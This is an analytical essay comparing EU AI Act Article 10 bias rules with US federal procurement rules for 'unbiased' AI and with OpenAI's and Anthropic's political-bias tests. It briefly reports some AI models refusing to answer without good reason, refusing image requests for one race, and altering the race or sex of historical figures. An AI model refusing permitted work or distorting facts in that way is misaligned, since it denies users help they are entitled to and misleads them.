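Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train and test high-risk systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires this data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people the system will be used on, and take account of the place and setting in which it will be used. Developers also have to state their assumptions about what the data measure. A company with the leadership scores described earlier would have to say what it thinks the scores show, but Article 10 doesn't specify which worldview it should adopt.

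Developers must then look for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take appropriate measures against them. So legislators have made part of the value judgement. A developer can't ignore a gap between ethnic groups just because the gap between musicians and people brushing their teeth is larger.

*It's complicated* (2025), a legal analysis, notes that the rule on correcting bias applies to algorithms' inputs but seems to come from research on fairness in their outputs. This is a weakness because models trained on balanced photographs can still make unbalanced predictions. The analysis also argues that appropriate measures must include non-technical ones.

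### Who fixes the reference population?

Article 10 ties representativeness to a system's "intended purpose". The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation (Springlex, *Article 10 Data and data governance*). The provider, usually the company that develops the system, therefore largely determines the reference population by how it describes its product.

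Suppose a company sells a program that ranks applicants for nursing jobs in Austria. Its training data could match the nurses who apply now, or everyone who might apply if job adverts didn't discourage older nurses. The phrase "sufficiently representative" doesn't specify which group the data should match.

They also don't settle how many people from a small group a test needs. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) argues that choosing a test set is a normative decision, because if the sample includes too few members of a subgroup, both the score and the stated confidence in it may be unreliable for that subgroup.

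Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them at the Commission's request, and companies that follow the official standards will be presumed to comply with the Act. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, see advantages in this, because standards bodies can react faster than legislators and companies get more legal certainty. But Davis and Schmidt also say the Act "outsources many of its difficult normative questions" to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. These bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to answer such questions themselves, and they may never find a consensus among people with opposing interests.

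The drafts support some of this concern. In June 2025, James Davenport, who convenes the working group on data and bias, presented an outline of the bias standard in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (2025). Its entry for measures of bias carries the note "help welcomed". By November 2026 there was a full draft, listed by the German standards institute, DIN, as *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026). Its abstract says that the standard includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". (A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital that uses it to hire nurses.) This is conditional neutrality, with the companies setting the goal. The abstract adds that this is "in the context of the AI Act", so a company presumably can't exclude illegal discrimination by leaving it out of its specification.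 A second draft, described in StandICT.eu's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, defines metrics for representativeness, but someone will still have to choose which population the data should represent.

### Sensitive data and the Digital Omnibus

To check whether a program treats ethnic groups differently, a developer usually has to know people's ethnicity. European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Article 10 of the EU AI Act originally included an exception for developers of high-risk systems who needed this data to detect and correct bias.

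In 2026 the EU widened the exception and moved it to Article 4a through a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the amendments on 8 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which came into force on 27 July. The exception now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and those that develop or use other AI systems. One example in the law is a tool that scores applications for public permits, which could shut some groups out of public services.

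A developer that uses sensitive data to correct bias must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must also protect the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked for such processing to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, the National Law Review reported, and the adopted text does say "strictly necessary". But somebody has to decide when processing meets that condition. Davenport's group was not trying to standardise this rule in 2025, partly because it didn't know how to standardise phrases like "strictly necessary".

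The exception only permits the newly covered organisations to act, and the law states that it does not oblige them to look for bias. A company that doesn't want to know whether its customer-service chatbot treats ethnic groups differently doesn't have to collect the data that might show it.

The Omnibus left the main requirements of Article 10 unchanged but postponed them because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company could start selling a hiring program in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years without meeting Article 10.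 However, if a system is intended for use by public authorities, its provider must comply by 2 August 2030.

### Does debiasing hide wider questions?

Some critics think the EU focused on the wrong problem. In 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) published *Beyond Debiasing*, a report it had commissioned from Balayn and Gürses, two researchers at Delft University of Technology. Balayn and Gürses argue that policies built around debiasing let technology companies decide what counts as discrimination and what is enough to correct it, and draw attention away from how AI changes society and who controls it. They accept debiasing for the narrow purposes it suits.

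The report is not an official EDRi position, but in its foreword EDRi's Sarah Chander makes a similar case. She writes that most of the harm to marginalised groups comes from using AI in societies that already discriminate, and that a focus on debiasing could encourage the use of harmful systems. For example, the developer of a program that assigns police patrols to districts could correct the arrest records to reflect actual crime in every district. Residents might still object to constant patrols, or think the city should spend the money on youth clubs, and changing the dataset would not resolve either objection.

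The finished Act partly answers this criticism. It bans some uses of AI and requires certain deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, so its rules can address whether anyone should use a system at all. But the criticism still applies to Article 10 itself, because the provider describes the system's purpose, chooses the data and makes the first judgement about which biases matter.

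### Executive Order 14319

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars models from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

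The administration is responding to real failures. The order mentions a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, which resembles the Gemini episode, and another that would not make pictures celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. It says the government should hesitate to regulate private companies' models but has a duty not to buy inaccurate ones. That distinction is reasonable, because federal agencies serve people of every party, and a citizen who asks one about a pension shouldn't get a political opinion with the answer. The order also leaves companies some freedom in how they comply, and lets them meet the rule on ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as the standing instructions they give a model.

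The main objection is that the order is not itself neutral. DEI is the only dogma it names, and its description of DEI includes both the suppression of facts about race or sex, which is a failure of accuracy whatever one's politics, and the "incorporation of concepts" like unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Researchers use some of these concepts to make factual claims that others can test. The Gender Shades audit, for instance, was explicitly intersectional because it measured errors for combinations of sex and skin type. Similarly, if a user asks why Black Americans are less likely than White Americans to own their homes, an accurate answer would probably mention redlining. An official could count that as historical accuracy under the order's first principle or as systemic racism under its second.

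The wording supports a defender's reading that DEI is one example among many, since "such as" introduces it, and that the ban on partisan judgements also protects against right-wing bias. But the officials who apply it work for the president who chose the example, and a later president could choose another. Vendors also have a reason to guess what the current administration considers ideological, because a vendor that breaks its contract and fails to fix the problem may have to pay for removing its model.

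### From the order to the contracts

The Office of Management and Budget's instructions to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), also known as M-26-04, are milder. They restate the second principle without the words "such as DEI" and rely mostly on disclosure. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report answers that violate the principles, and a summary of the model, system or data.

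An agency can ask for more, including the model's standing instructions, its content filters and the results of any bias tests. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with rules from any government other than the US federal government, which would include changes made for Article 10. The memorandum sets no threshold for neutrality, so each agency has to judge from the documents whether a model is neutral enough. National security systems are exempt, though the office encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the office's director extends it.

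The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, went further in the same direction. It received more than 75 comments on a draft contract clause in the summer of 2026, and several objected to the term "unbiased AI principles". *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the version issued that autumn mostly drops the term, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that prioritises accuracy and objectivity. The clause also caps what a vendor pays for removing a model at 25% of the value of the affected order.

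Vendors can more easily show that they made an effort than that their model is neutral. But the government keeps the right to run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend a model at any time. Whoever designs those tests will have to decide what counts as ideological content and when a user has asked for it. The answer about home ownership would be a good test case.

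The Pentagon kept the original language. In a memorandum of 20 October 2026, its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, told the armed forces that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the guidance includes templates for choosing what a vendor must disclose, asking for it and writing it into the contract. Each part of the department can adapt the templates to the risks of a particular purchase. A company could therefore sell the same model under a Pentagon contract that requires neutrality and a GSA contract that barely mentions it.

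### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias

M-26-04 suggests testing models with pairs of prompts on political topics, but leaves the details to vendors. Two of the largest developers had published their own tests shortly before.

OpenAI's test, from October 2025, has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in wording. Another model grades the answers for five faults:

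- stating political opinions as its own;
- covering one side when several views are legitimate;
- inflaming the user's political feelings;
- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and that strongly worded liberal questions drew more bias than strongly worded conservative ones. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed any sign of political bias. That estimate covers all answers, most of which have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 100 were political, up to 1% of political answers could be biased.

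Anthropic's November 2025 test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. For example, one request might ask for an essay supporting a Democratic health policy, and the other for an essay supporting a Republican one. A grading model checks whether the two answers are equally detailed and helpful. Separate scores measure how often the model mentions opposing views and how often it refuses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic published the test for others to use and ran it again on later models, beginning with Claude Opus 4.5.

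The two companies judge answers by different standards. OpenAI compares them with an ideal answer that is calm, impersonal and fair to each legitimate view, so someone has to decide which views are legitimate. Anthropic's standard is symmetry between left and right, which depends on someone's choice of which requests are mirror images. By that standard, a model would count as even-handed if it wrote equally misleading essays for both sides, or equally good ones on a question where the evidence strongly favours one side. The second case repeats the mistake of a journalist who gives climate sceptics equal time.

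A model can also pass one test and fail the other. Suppose it answers angry questions about Republicans with angry criticism of them, and does the same for Democrats. It would do well on Anthropic's main score, which measures whether a model treats the parties symmetrically, but OpenAI's graders would mark down both answers for inflaming the user. An agency that accepts either result as proof of neutrality has adopted that company's idea of neutrality. Both tests concentrate on American politics, and a position that counts as moderate in the United States may be on the right in Sweden.

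### What each approach leaves people to decide

Neither approach avoids value judgements. Each makes some of them in the legal text and assigns the rest to somebody.

| | AI Act, Article 10 | US federal purchasing |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | Data for high-risk systems | Mainly the answers of language models that agencies buy |
| Which biases matter | Threats to safety or fundamental rights, and illegal discrimination | Untruthful answers and partisan or ideological ones |
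| Who describes the use | The provider | The agency that buys the model |
| Who fills in the details | Standards bodies and providers | Budget and purchasing officials, and vendors |
| Who checks | The provider first, then assessors and national authorities | The agency, using vendors' documents and its own tests |

The European list of biases has a stronger democratic basis, because an elected parliament and national governments agreed on it and it draws on existing discrimination law. An elected president issued the American order, but without a vote in Congress, and his successor can withdraw it the same way. However, the order is more open about one kind of judgement, because it lets a developer keep an ideological position if users can readily see it. Article 10 has no similar provision for a nurse who wants to know which population the hiring program's developer had in mind, and the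 technical documentation goes to authorities and assessors instead.

Disclosure is still useful. An official who learns that a vendor tested 1,350 pairs of requests can ask who chose the pairs. Such disclosure is close to the approximate neutrality that Fisher and colleagues defend. But the official needs her own standard to decide whether a disclosed choice is acceptable.

The two sets of rules could even conflict. Suppose a language model summarises job applications for both a European employer and an American federal agency, and describes women less favourably than equally qualified men. Both Article 10 and the American principle of truth-seeking give its developer a reason to correct the summaries to match the applicants' records. But suppose the developer also adjusts the model to recommend women and men at equal rates. In Europe, the developer might defend this adjustment as a measure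 against discrimination, although a rejected man could challenge it. An American official could consider it "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", which is part of the executive order's definition of DEI.
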